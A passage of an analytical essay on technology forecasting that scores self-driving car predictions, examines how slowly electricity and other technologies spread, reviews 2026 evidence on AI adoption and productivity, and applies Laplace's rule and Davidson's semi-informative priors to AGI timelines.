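| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | 14 cities by September 2026 |
| Driverless taxis that stop wherever the rider wants, in part of a major city | 2032 | San Francisco in 2024 |

The last prediction looks eight years too late, and Brooks acknowledges that Waymo offers a service that "looks and feels like this". He does not count the prediction as wrong, because Waymo's cars get help from people in a control centre when they are stuck. He applied the same rule to Cruise in 2023, after the company admitted that people intervened a few percent of the time.

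Critics can fairly object that he changed his criteria. He did not mention remote staff in his 2018 table, and he described the 2032 service there as what Uber and ordinary taxis already do. Waymo's remote helpers look through the car's cameras and tell it what to do next, but they do not steer it, and no one in the vehicle can drive it.

Brooks replies that in 2018 everyone took "self-driving" to mean no human help at all, and that the need for help affects whether the business can make money. He has a good example in the power cut that darkened traffic lights across San Francisco on 20 December 2025. So many cars requested confirmation at once that Waymo's staff couldn't keep up, and stationary cars blocked junctions. But he also wrote that remote help was believed to happen every few miles, whereas California's figures show a stop for help about every 200 miles. Those figures may leave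 out requests a car sends without stopping, but they suggest that remote staff support the cars rather than drive them. The 2032 date was too late for taxis that passengers can use, though it may still prove right for taxis that never need human help.

### Where robotaxis stood in late 2026

Waymo expanded quickly in 2026. Compton (2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) counted 14 cities in September, after Denver, San Diego and Tampa had opened to some users. Herger (2026, *4 Million Trips Per Month?*) counted 13 metropolitan areas at about the same time. In October, Waymo announced that anyone could hail a ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (*From the road*, 2026). Two weeks later, it was adding almost 250 square miles across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

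Hubbard's figures, which come from the California Public Utilities Commission, are the most reliable measure of use. Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. Its cars had 201 collisions in the third quarter, counting even the slightest contact. That is 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in the seven quarters for which the commission has published comparable data.

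Herger's headline figure of four million trips a month, based on Bloomberg's estimates, equals about 900,000 rides a week nationally. If the cars drove as far per ride as California's did, they would cover about 400 million miles a year, or one in every 8,000 miles that Americans drive. Waymo does not publish its fleet size, but an outside count that Brooks quotes put it at 1,836 cars in August 2025, about 0.0007% of the cars in the country. A fleet ten times as large would still be less than 0.01%.

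Whether self-driving cars become widespread in the 2030s or the 2040s depends on the growth rate. In *Autonomous vehicle timeline*, Stewart (2025) extrapolated Waymo's mileage and projected near-ubiquity around 2034 if miles tripled every year, as they had from 2014 to 2019, or around 2044 if they grew at the average rate since 2014, 75% a year. Stewart started from about 40 million miles. If the 200 million of August 2026 counts the same kind of driving, the total nearly tripled each year in between. But California rides grew by only 50%, and at that rate the national total would match all American driving in about 2049. These dates don't account for the slowdown that normally comes as a market fills.

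### Scoring the three milestones

| Forecast | Predicted date | Outcome | Time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ability:** Olson's curve reaches human safety (2019) | 2036 | 2025, for serious injuries | about 0.4 |
| **Product:** Litman's self-driving cars on sale (2014) | around 2020 | not by April 2026 | at least 1.9 |
| **Product:** Christiano's ten cities (2016) | July 2023 | early 2026 | about 1.4 |
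| **Product:** Brooks's taxi that stops anywhere (2018) | 2032 or later | 2024, with remote helpers | at most 0.5 |
| **Product:** Urmson's handful of cities (2019) | 2024 to 2029 | five by the end of 2025 | about 0.9 |
| **Widespread use:** Urmson's son needs no licence (2015) | late 2019 | not yet | at least 2.6 |

The date when self-driving cars became capable depends on the standard used. A car completed a trip alone in 2015, so the engineers who said the technology worked were right. Evidence that it drove more safely than people came ten years later. Extrapolating from disengagements gave a date that was too late, because disengagements are much more common than the event engineers cared about.

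The comparison with consumer electronics was too optimistic about self-driving services, and Brooks was too pessimistic. The best forecasts predicted a limited service in a few cities. For private cars that drive themselves everywhere, even Litman's cautious assumption was too early.

Forecasts of when self-driving cars will be widely used can't be scored yet, though the dates executives predicted have already proved wrong. The history of car technologies remains the best guide to how long households will take to replace their own cars with self-driving ones. It is a weaker guide to self-driving taxis, which are already common in some places. Christiano guessed in 2026 that Waymo had about a quarter of San Francisco's ride-hailing market.

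### Why the wait was so long

Developers spent much of their time on rare events. An American driver covers about 13,000 miles a year, so at the human rate of one death per 100 million miles, a person would have to drive for more than 7,000 years to cause one. A demonstration lasts an afternoon and includes almost none of the situations that matter. Brooks describes one such situation from 2025, when a delivery truck stood on a steep street outside his house with a nine-foot load sticking out. A Waymo tried three times to squeeze past, and he blocked it on foot each time. A human driver would have seen at once that the truck was not going to move, and would have turned round.

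Proving that the cars are safe takes even longer, because a company needs permission to expand before it can drive enough miles. *Certified Control* (2021) calculates that a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is safer than human drivers. A fleet that killed people at the human rate would have about a 6% chance of driving that far without a death. The paper adds that any change to the software invalidates the evidence. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calculates that it would take 30 billion miles to show that a car is a thousand times safer than a person.

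Larger fleets need less time to demonstrate their safety. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that at 50,000 rides a week, Waymo would need perhaps 20 years without a death to show it was no worse than an average driver. In the third quarter of 2026, its cars drove 33.3 million miles in California alone. At that rate, they would reach 275 million miles in about two years.

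Cost also slowed the spread. Removing the driver saves a wage, but the company still pays for remote staff, cleaning, charging and people to close doors that passengers leave open. In that quarter, 47.9% of Waymo's California miles had no rider aboard. Waymo had raised $5.6 billion for expansion, and at the end of 2025 its revenue was running at about $350 million a year. Few companies can fund this kind of expansion for long, and Brooks thinks the whole US effort would stall if both Waymo and Amazon's Zoox failed.

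Regulators and accidents determined how quickly self-driving services expanded in particular places. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked down, and the company was not fully open about it. Cruise's owner, GM, suspended the service that year. California did not approve Waymo's expansion to 18 counties until August 2026. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months that summer. Its weekly rides in California fell in May and June before reaching a record in September.

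## The slow spread of electricity and other industrial technologies

Factory owners keep their machines and buildings even longer than households keep their cars, and they often have to reorganize the whole business before a new technology becomes profitable. The best-known example used to argue that technologies spread slowly is the electric motor in American factories.

### Forty years to electrify a factory

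In *Computer And Dynamo* (1989), the economic historian Paul David described the slow spread of electricity and compared the computer with the dynamo, a machine that generates electric current. Light bulbs were available by 1879, and generating stations opened in New York and London by 1881. Yet *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* reports that at the turn of the century only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Motors did not supply half of that power until about 1920.

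The design of factories held back the electric motor, which had worked well for years. History News Network describes how a single steam engine powered an entire production line, with floors stacked around it and drive belts that all ran at the same speed. Managers had to place machines near the engine instead of in the order of the work. Many early buyers of electric motors put one where the steam engine had been and kept the belts, which saved some fuel but little else. The large gains came when every machine had its own motor. Owners could then build on one floor, arrange the machines to suit the work and switch off the idle ones. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the change to between 1880 and 1930 and concludes that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output from the same labour and equipment.

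Each part of the switch from steam to electric power in factories had its own delay. It made no sense to scrap working steam engines and buildings, so motors spread first in growing industries that were building new plants. Power companies had to build stations and lines, and regulators had to decide what the companies could charge. Architects and engineers had to learn how to design the new factories. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) describes similar obstacles for other technologies, such as the car, which needed roads, petrol stations and repair services as well as car plants.

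The gains came in the 1920s, when productivity growth in American manufacturing rose by about five percentage points. David compared industries and attributed roughly half of that rise to the spread of motors. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of the motors from that of the new buildings that housed them, but this fits his argument that the motors brought little benefit without the new buildings.

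David wanted to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. Intel launched its first microprocessor in 1971, so by 1990 the technology was about as old as electric power had been in 1900. Factory productivity accelerated about 40 years after the first generating stations, so if the comparison is taken literally, computers should have had the same effect around 2010. American productivity growth actually picked up in the mid-1990s, and Smith (2026) notes in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that the boom was well under way by 1998. Counting from 1990, the wait was about five years instead of 20, a time ratio of about 0.25.

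David's comparison correctly suggested that the gains were coming, though he did not predict a year. The economist Paul Krugman made a less accurate prediction in 1998, when he wrote that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet's economic impact had been "no greater than the fax machine's".

### How long other technologies took

Electricity is a single case, and proponents of the slow-spread argument may have picked it because it spread slowly. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003, including railways, telephones, electricity and the internet. They estimated the adoption lag, the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in each country. They inferred arrival dates from the shape of each country's usage curve, assuming that use grows quickly just after a technology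 arrives and more slowly later. For steam and motor ships, whose invention they date to an American patent of 1788, they estimate arrival in the United States in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

The average adoption lag was 47 years in the earlier version of Comin and Hobijn's paper and 45 in the version published in 2010. In the earlier version, the median was 35 years and the standard deviation was 39, so the average is a poor guide to any particular technology. Ships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation, and differences between countries explained 18%.

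The model's estimates were implausible for almost a third of the country-technology pairs, placing adoption more than ten years before the invention, and the researchers left those out. The lag also ends when a country starts to use a technology, long before most people have it. Sailing ships, for example, still carried nearly all American trade in 1813. But the average includes many poor countries, and the United States and Britain adopted new technologies much sooner than the rest of the world. A forecaster who applies 47 years to the widespread use of AI in America is therefore making two errors in opposite directions, which may or may not cancel out.

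Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, measured how long 13 energy and consumer technologies took to go from the first laboratory version to 20% of their peak number in use, a rough measure of widespread use. The median was 32 years, and the range was 20 to 69 years.

| Technology and market | Invented | On sale | 20% of peak use | Total years |
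|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, United States | 1885 | 1908 | 1954 | 69 |
| Solar power, Germany | 1954 | 1991 | 2009 | 55 |
| Nuclear power, France | 1941 | 1959 | 1980 | 39 |
| Mobile phone, United States | 1970 | 1983 | 1999 | 29 |
| Cash machine, United Kingdom | 1964 | 1971 | 1986 | 22 |
| LCD television, worldwide | 1988 | 1993 | 2008 | 20 |

Gross and colleagues were surprised that the car took 69 years, but that figure comes largely from their rule, which counts the years until a technology reaches 20% of its peak. The number of cars in the US peaked at 258 million in 2014, so the car did not reach 20%, or about 52 million, until 1954, even though more than half of American families already owned one by the late 1920s. The rule can also make young technologies look fast, because if their use is still growing, 20% of today's number is less than 20% of the eventual peak. All 13 technologies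 were commercial successes, so the median doesn't include inventions that never spread.

Power generation technologies took a median of 43 years to develop and spread, compared with 27 for consumer and other end-use products. Most of the difference was in development, which took a median of 24 years for power technologies, twice as long as for the other products. Power technologies then took 19 years to spread, compared with 15. The sample included only four power technologies, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the slowest industries are slow partly because their inventions are hard to develop, not only because customers are slow to buy them.

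### Shorter lags and software

Both long-run studies of countries found that newer technologies arrive sooner after their invention. In Comin and Hobijn's data, a technology invented ten years later than another reached countries 4.3 years sooner after its invention, on average. Fink and colleagues extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. The average lag was 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 and 15 years for those invented after 2000.

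Part of this fall appears only because newer technologies have had less time to spread. No country can yet have taken 30 years to adopt a technology that appeared in 2005, and the slowest countries may be missing from the data. But Comin and Hobijn found almost the same rate of improvement among technologies invented before 1950, which had at least half a century to spread before the data ended, so most of the acceleration is probably real.

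The fall in adoption lags can't continue indefinitely, as Comin and Hobijn acknowledge. Starting from a lag of 15 years for the personal computers of the 1970s, a fall of 4.3 years per decade reaches zero for technologies invented around 2010. In a sense the lag has reached zero, since people in most countries could open ChatGPT on the day OpenAI released it in 2022. For software delivered over the internet, the date of arrival is no longer very informative, and the useful measure is how heavily people use it. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopted technologies, but falling further behind in how much they used them.

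Whether AI is comparable to electricity depends on what its users have to wait for. Someone who wants a chatbot already has a phone, an internet connection and the habit of typing questions into a screen, and the expensive new equipment is in the developer's data centres. Gross and colleagues found that products that replaced a familiar product took a median of 27 years, against 35.5 for products that needed a new market. LCD televisions took less than half as long as the cathode-ray sets they replaced. Personal use of AI should spread even faster.

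A hospital or insurer that wants AI to take over part of its work is closer to the steam-age factory. It can give its staff a chatbot in an afternoon, much as a factory owner could swap one engine for another. To gain much more, it has to change who does which task, who checks the result and who is liable for mistakes. For this kind of use, the software's low cost removes only one of the delays David described.

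### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor apply this history to AI in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products built on those methods, and the adoption of those products. They argue that where mistakes have serious consequences, adoption lags decades behind innovation, because people, organisations and institutions can change only so fast. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

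*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on Substack, argues that AI need not be continuous with past technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. This is a fair objection to the label "normal technology", but it does less to weaken the forecast of slow adoption, which depends on how organisations behave and would hold for any invention that required them to reorganise. A stronger objection is that AI might do some of the reorganising itself. An electric motor could not design a factory or train its workers, but an AI system may be able to rewrite a company's software and teach its staff.

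In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan reject the strongest version of that objection, the belief that superintelligence would remove every obstacle. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so they ask how testing could become faster. On this view, policy can shorten the lag, which makes a fixed figure such as 40 years harder to defend. Their four main theses give no number of years.

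### The evidence four years after ChatGPT

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), by economists at the US Federal Reserve, describes a usual sequence in which a technology becomes better and cheaper, then firms adopt it widely, and only then do gains appear in national productivity statistics. AI has moved through the early part of this sequence very quickly, and more than a billion people now use it. *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026) cites a survey from August 2025, less than three years after ChatGPT's release, in which more than half of working-age Americans had used generative AI. If only two in five of them used it regularly, the country had already passed 20% of the highest possible peak, the threshold that Gross and colleagues used. The fastest consumer product in their sample, the video recorder, took eight years from going on sale to reach that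 threshold.

Spending has grown just as fast. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in a securities filing that its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. That twelvefold rise shows that customers don't always take decades to start paying for a new technology. But the company's worldwide revenue, at an annual rate of $68 billion, equals only about 0.2% of US output.

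Many businesses use AI, but most of them use it lightly. About 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to the Census Bureau (Allen 2026, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*). In a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries at about the same time, 69% of businesses reported using it (American Action Forum, *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*). The gap probably reflects which firms answered and what counted as use. Neither figure is comparable with David's 5% for electric motors, which measured the share of factory power that came from motors, because a firm counts as an AI user even if only one employee drafts emails with it. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*) conclude that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all.

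The productivity gains are correspondingly hard to find. Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, wrote in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (November 2026) that the signs of such gains are "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had raised US output by about 0.3%, or 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom, but this increase comes from extra spending rather than more efficient work.

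Some economists see more progress. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 because firms were starting to benefit from earlier investment. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* gives a reason to doubt this. Output per hour grew about 2.5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, but a productivity measure that adjusts for how hard firms were working their staff and equipment grew only 0.07%. Carollo and colleagues also think the recent pickup mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI.

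The small gains from AI so far fit the comparison with electricity, but a forecaster who thought AI was overrated would have predicted them too. Economists call the usual pattern a J-curve, because measured productivity can dip while firms pay to learn a new technology and rise once they have learned it. In an interview reported in Feng (2026), Furman said that perhaps 10% of firms had already made large gains, while some others had become less productive because they had hired people to experiment. He expects annual productivity growth of about 2.5% instead of 1.5%, far below the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. An extra percentage point a year would make the economy about 22% larger after 20 years, though the change would look gradual in any one year.

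### What slow spread reveals about the date of an ability

Forecasts based on the slow spread of past technologies count from the date of invention, so, like Litman's comparison with automatic transmissions, they can't predict that date. If one forecaster expects AGI in 2030 and another in 2060, and both assume it will take 20 years to spread, they will predict widespread use in 2050 and 2080. The history of electricity doesn't show which forecast is more likely to be right.

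It is also difficult to choose a starting date for AI. Gross and colleagues counted from the first laboratory version. Adding their median of 32 years to the first trainable neural networks of the late 1950s gives a date around 1990. Starting instead from the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, gives 2049. If AGI turns out to need a new invention, the 32 years have not yet begun.

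Slow adoption also does not show that a technology lacks an ability. In 1900 an observer could have visited dozens of factories without seeing an electric motor, although motors had worked for years. Likewise, AI's small effect on productivity in 2026 does not show what AI is unable to do. Narayanan and Kapoor warned against the reverse mistake of treating a weak model as evidence for slow adoption. When disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 model drew some people to their view in 2025, they suggested that these people might not have understood the thesis, which did not depend on how good the latest model was.

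The slow spread of AI could indirectly delay the development of new abilities. Developers pay for training partly with money from customers or from investors who expect customers, so weak demand would eventually limit the computation they could buy. Anthropic's revenue suggests that demand has not been weak so far. Some systems also improve through use, as self-driving cars do when they encounter rare situations on the road. But AI developers can use their own systems for AI research without waiting for hospitals or insurers to reorganise, and according to Carollo and colleagues, AI already appears to be speeding up research and development.

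Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and they base their doubts on evidence about AI rather than on the history of electricity. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, and those results will be better evidence about when AI can do research than how long factories took to replace their steam engines.

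## Missed dates and base rates of success

The slow-spread argument is about how long a technology takes to spread once it works. Another argument discounts a forecast because earlier forecasts gave dates that were too early. This missed-dates argument is about how long the technology takes to work in the first place. The discount is reasonable if the same kind of forecaster keeps making the same mistake about the same event, so it matters who made the old forecasts and what they predicted.

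### The first AI forecasts

The British mathematician I. J. Good postponed his date much as we would expect from the argument. Muehlhauser traced Good's forecasts to their original sources. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978 for a machine that could take over the hardest scientific problems. In 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity, in about 1994, give or take ten years. His date moved 16 years later in the eight years between the last two forecasts. Nobody had built either machine by the end of 2026, so the time ratio is at least 4 for the 1962 forecast and 2.3 for the 1970 one.

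Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, may never have made the most famous of these forecasts. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. There are other reasons to doubt the article, which got Alan Turing's first name wrong and claimed that a robot that could barely manage a straight corridor could explore the moon alone for months. But Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". That forecast had failed by the late 1990s, and a grader should score it instead of the *Life* quotation.

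Herbert Simon, who had predicted a computer chess champion, wrote in 1960 that within 20 years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. He was wrong, even though he was predicting only what machines could do, not how widely they would be used. He expected people to keep the jobs in which machines had the smallest advantage, such as driving earth-moving equipment.

In 1972 researchers surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near artificial intelligence. Asked when computers would show adult human intelligence, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years and 42% said later. By 2022 the first two groups had turned out to be wrong, but the third and largest group may still be right.

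Muehlhauser found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. For about 15 years, a small group of colleagues gave dates that were much too early. After that, few experts gave dates at all. In a collection of 65 published forecasts, only three came from between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to one narrow task. Quiggin's joke that superhuman AI, like fusion, is always 20 years away therefore describes the early record poorly.

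The list of missed dates also leaves out most of the sceptics. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described function. That is a fair description of today's neural networks. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off. He gave no year, and neither did most early papers on AI, so a list of dates can't include them.

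Japan's Fifth Generation project is another well-known AI failure, but it had a different goal. The trade ministry ran it from 1982 to 1992 at a cost of ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million), according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). Shapiro (1992), an outside evaluator, quotes its aim as hardware and software for "knowledge information processing", which its planners expected to be the main use of computers in the 1990s. According to a San José State University history of the project, it was also supposed to produce operating systems that worked out what the user wanted and then did it. When it ended, its head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said critics were attacking it "because we have failed to achieve such grand goals".

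*Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (Bibel, 1992), by another evaluator, credited the project with enormous gains from parallel computing. The project missed a date for a product, not for AGI. People can now tell a language model what they want in ordinary words, but this took about 40 years from the project's start instead of ten, and these models don't use the logic programming the project relied on.

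### Fusion power

Fusion power would generate electricity by joining light atomic nuclei. In 1968 the physicist David Rose predicted that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years later, according to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*. His latest date was therefore 2003. Fusion has still not reached the grid, so the time ratio is already at least 1.7. In 2010 Ed Moses, who ran the National Ignition Facility, a laser fusion laboratory in California, promised "clean fusion power this decade", according to the Long Now Foundation's *A fusion breakthrough a lesson on the pace of progress*.

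Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, collected 45 statements published between 1986 and 2022 about how long fusion would take. They fitted a curve to the statements about the first plant to supply the grid. Adding each predicted wait to the year of its statement gives the date that fusion researchers expected.

| Year of the statements | Expected wait (years) | Implied date |
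|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

The predicted date for fusion moved 29 years later between 1992 and 2012, and then stopped moving. Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke about fusion always being 30 years away is wrong, but their data don't support much confidence in that. About a dozen of the 45 statements are versions of the joke, including one from a 2011 book whose author wanted to refute it. A straight-line fit to the data shows no statistically significant trend, although a curved fit does. Many of the recent statements come from or quote private fusion companies, which need investors.

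The laboratory's most famous result came in December 2022, when a fusion reaction released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the fuel. However, the reaction released only about 1% of the energy needed to create the laser beams (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). The experiment was an advance in physics, but a power station using those lasers would need roughly a hundred times the output just to break even.

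Some fusion forecasts also came with conditions that people later forgot. A 1976 US government plan gave several dates for a working reactor, depending on the budget, and projected that the smallest budget would never produce one. Actual spending soon fell below even that level. A forecast that depends on funding has not failed if the funding never comes, but someone who repeats only the date will count it as a miss.

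### Cultured meat

The best-scored set of missed dates is for cultured meat, which producers grow from animal cells without raising an animal. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (2021) collected 273 public predictions, most of them from companies in the industry. By the end of 2021, 90 of the predictions about products reaching the market had come due. Ten were right, and the other 80 gave dates that were too early. No correct prediction was made more than seven years ahead.

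Most of the correct predictions were right because of one small launch in December 2020, when a private members' club in Singapore began serving chicken nuggets made of about 70% cultured meat. The maker lost money on each nugget. Three of the first nine correct predictions were right only because they gave a minimum number of years. In December 2018, for example, the Israeli company Aleph Farms said its steak would not be on sale for at least two years. In the same month, it also expected the steak to be ready to sell within two years. *Aleph Farms to launch cultivated steak in Singapore after regulatory approval* (Chakraborty, 2026) reports that the company now aims to launch it in Singapore restaurants in 2027, so the time ratio for that second prediction is at least 4.

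The American company Memphis Meats, now called Upside Foods, did not make more accurate forecasts as it gained experience. In January 2016 its founders expected to have products on the market within five years. In March 2018 the company aimed to be on restaurant menus by 2019. Its chicken reached a restaurant in 2023, about two and a half years after the first date and three and a half after the second.

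The 80 failures, like those of the car executives, were not independent of one another. One reader of the scored list, a former cultured-meat scientist, blamed problems far harder than most people knew "or would care to admit". Another suggested wishful thinking, since many people in the field want to end factory farming. The futurist Anders Sandberg suspected that pessimists rarely publish dates, as with early AI. These explanations are good reasons to discount the next company's launch date, but weaker reasons to discount a forecast from someone who isn't selling a product.

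Correcting for past optimism can also go too far. *Rethinking the future of cultured meat* reports that two evaluators thought a sceptical 2022 forecast was probably too pessimistic, partly because of a units error and the small number of forecasters. Events since then have been mixed. Upside began selling a blend of cultured chicken and plant protein to restaurants and universities in November 2026 (Ataman, 2026, *Cultivated meat company Upside Foods reaches commercial-scale launch*). But its competitor Believer Meats had closed by June (Harvey, 2026, *Upside Foods eyes factory of defunct cultivated-protein peer Believer Meats*), and investment in the industry has dried up (The Week, 2026, *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry*).

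### Laplace's rule

Probability theory can show how much a run of failures should lower a forecast. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. His rule of succession adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, then takes the share of successes. After *N* sunrises, the chance of another is (*N* + 1)/(*N* + 2).

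A forecaster can use the same idea for a technology that has not arrived. Treat each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and start with one imaginary success and *b* imaginary failures. A larger *b* means that the forecaster expected the problem to be harder. After *n* real years of failure, the record contains one success in 1 + *b* + *n* trials, so the chance of failing again next year is (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + 1). If that year fails too, the chance of failing in the following one is (*b* + *n* + 1)/(*b* + *n* + 2). To get the chance of *k* failures in a row, multiply *k* such fractions. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves (*b* + *n*)/(*b* + *n* + *k*). The chance of at least one success is the remainder:

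chance of success in the next *k* years = *k*/(*b* + *n* + *k*)

AI became a research field in 1956, so by 2026 it had gone 70 years without AGI. Under Laplace's rule, *b* is 1, and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or 12%. If the chance in the first year was 1 in 300, *b* is 299, and the ten-year chance is 10/379, or 2.6%.

| Chance of success in the first year | Ten-year chance in 1956 | Ten-year chance in 2026 |
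|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 12% |
| 1 in 50 | 17% | 8% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 6% |
| 1 in 300 | 3.2% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% |

Seventy years of failure to build AGI should completely change an extreme optimist's mind but have little effect on a pessimist's estimate. Someone who thinks AGI has a 1% chance of arriving in the next decade can't justify that figure with the missed dates. Nearly all of that pessimism must come from an initial belief that the problem is very hard, and that belief needs its own evidence.

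*The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) recounts that the philosophers John Venn and John Maynard Keynes were among those who ridiculed Laplace's rule. When the rule is used to predict dates, its answer wrongly depends on the unit of time, as *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) illustrates with earthquakes. Suppose a region has had none for ten years. If a trial is a decade, the rule gives a 33% chance of an earthquake in the next decade. If a trial is a year, it gives 48%. Sevilla and Erdil's correction gives a chance of *t*/(*T* + *t*) for the next *t* years after *T* years without the event, which is the formula above with *b* set to zero. For AGI this gives 12.5%. They warn that the corrected formula gives too high a chance when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

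With this version, the chance reaches 50% when *t* equals *T*, so the median wait is always as long as the time already spent. The physicist Peter Turchi noticed the same pattern in 60 years of fusion briefings. When the research programmes were ten years old, the reactor was said to be ten years away, and when they were 30 years old, it was said to be 30 years away (Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*). He meant this as a joke about broken promises, but a forecaster who knew only the programme's age and applied the rule would have given the same dates. Each year without success would move the median date back by two years. Good's last two dates moved at this speed, and the speech researchers' dates between 1997 and 2009 moved at one and a half years per year. Receding dates therefore show that the forecasters had little information about how close they were, but not necessarily that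 they were dishonest or had poor judgment.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Here *b* expresses the prior, the probability someone assigns before seeing the evidence. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) objects that Laplace's choice implies a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research, although ambitious projects are known to take longer. Davidson instead chose *b* from the history of other technologies. The resulting prior is "semi-informative" because it uses that history but ignores how close AI researchers seem to be to AGI.

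The four reference classes are the ones that gave the probabilities for 2036 quoted at the start. For ambitious research goals, Davidson listed 11 that scientists had reached, with a median time of 75 years. The list contains only successes, so he cautiously guessed that a serious field has a 25% chance of reaching a central aim within 100 years. With *n* = 0 and *k* = 100, the formula gives 100/(*b* + 100) = 25%, so *b* is 300 and the first-year chance is about 1 in 300. A more optimistic guess, 50% within 50 years, gives about 1 in 50. Mathematical conjectures gave 1 in 170, and transformative technologies gave less than 1 in 130. Davidson also argued that the chance should be below 1 in 100, because a higher chance for every exciting technology now under development would predict an implausible number of breakthroughs per decade. He settled on 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to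 1 in 100, and called all four arguments fairly weak.

The definition of a trial affects the estimate almost as much as *b* does. With calendar years as trials, Davidson's central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 4%. It was 8% when he defined a trial as a 1% increase in the total work that AI researchers have ever done. The number of AI papers had grown about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for the number of American researchers in all fields, so AI was going through trials faster than a typical field.

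In the third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run so far. Davidson started from the computation that $1 could buy in 1956. By 2020 the largest run used nearly 18 orders of magnitude more, 11 from falling prices and the rest from higher spending. He expected it to grow by another 3.3 to 6.3 orders of magnitude by 2036. If *b* is close to zero, the chance of AGI by then is 3.3/21, or 16%, at the low end and 6.3/24, or 26%, at the high end. Davidson's larger *b* gave a central estimate of about 10%. He then raised it to 15%, mostly by giving half the weight to versions that start counting much later and so leave out most of the years of failure. The low end assumed that the most expensive training run of 2036 would cost $100 million, but by 2025 GPT-4.5 had cost about four times that.

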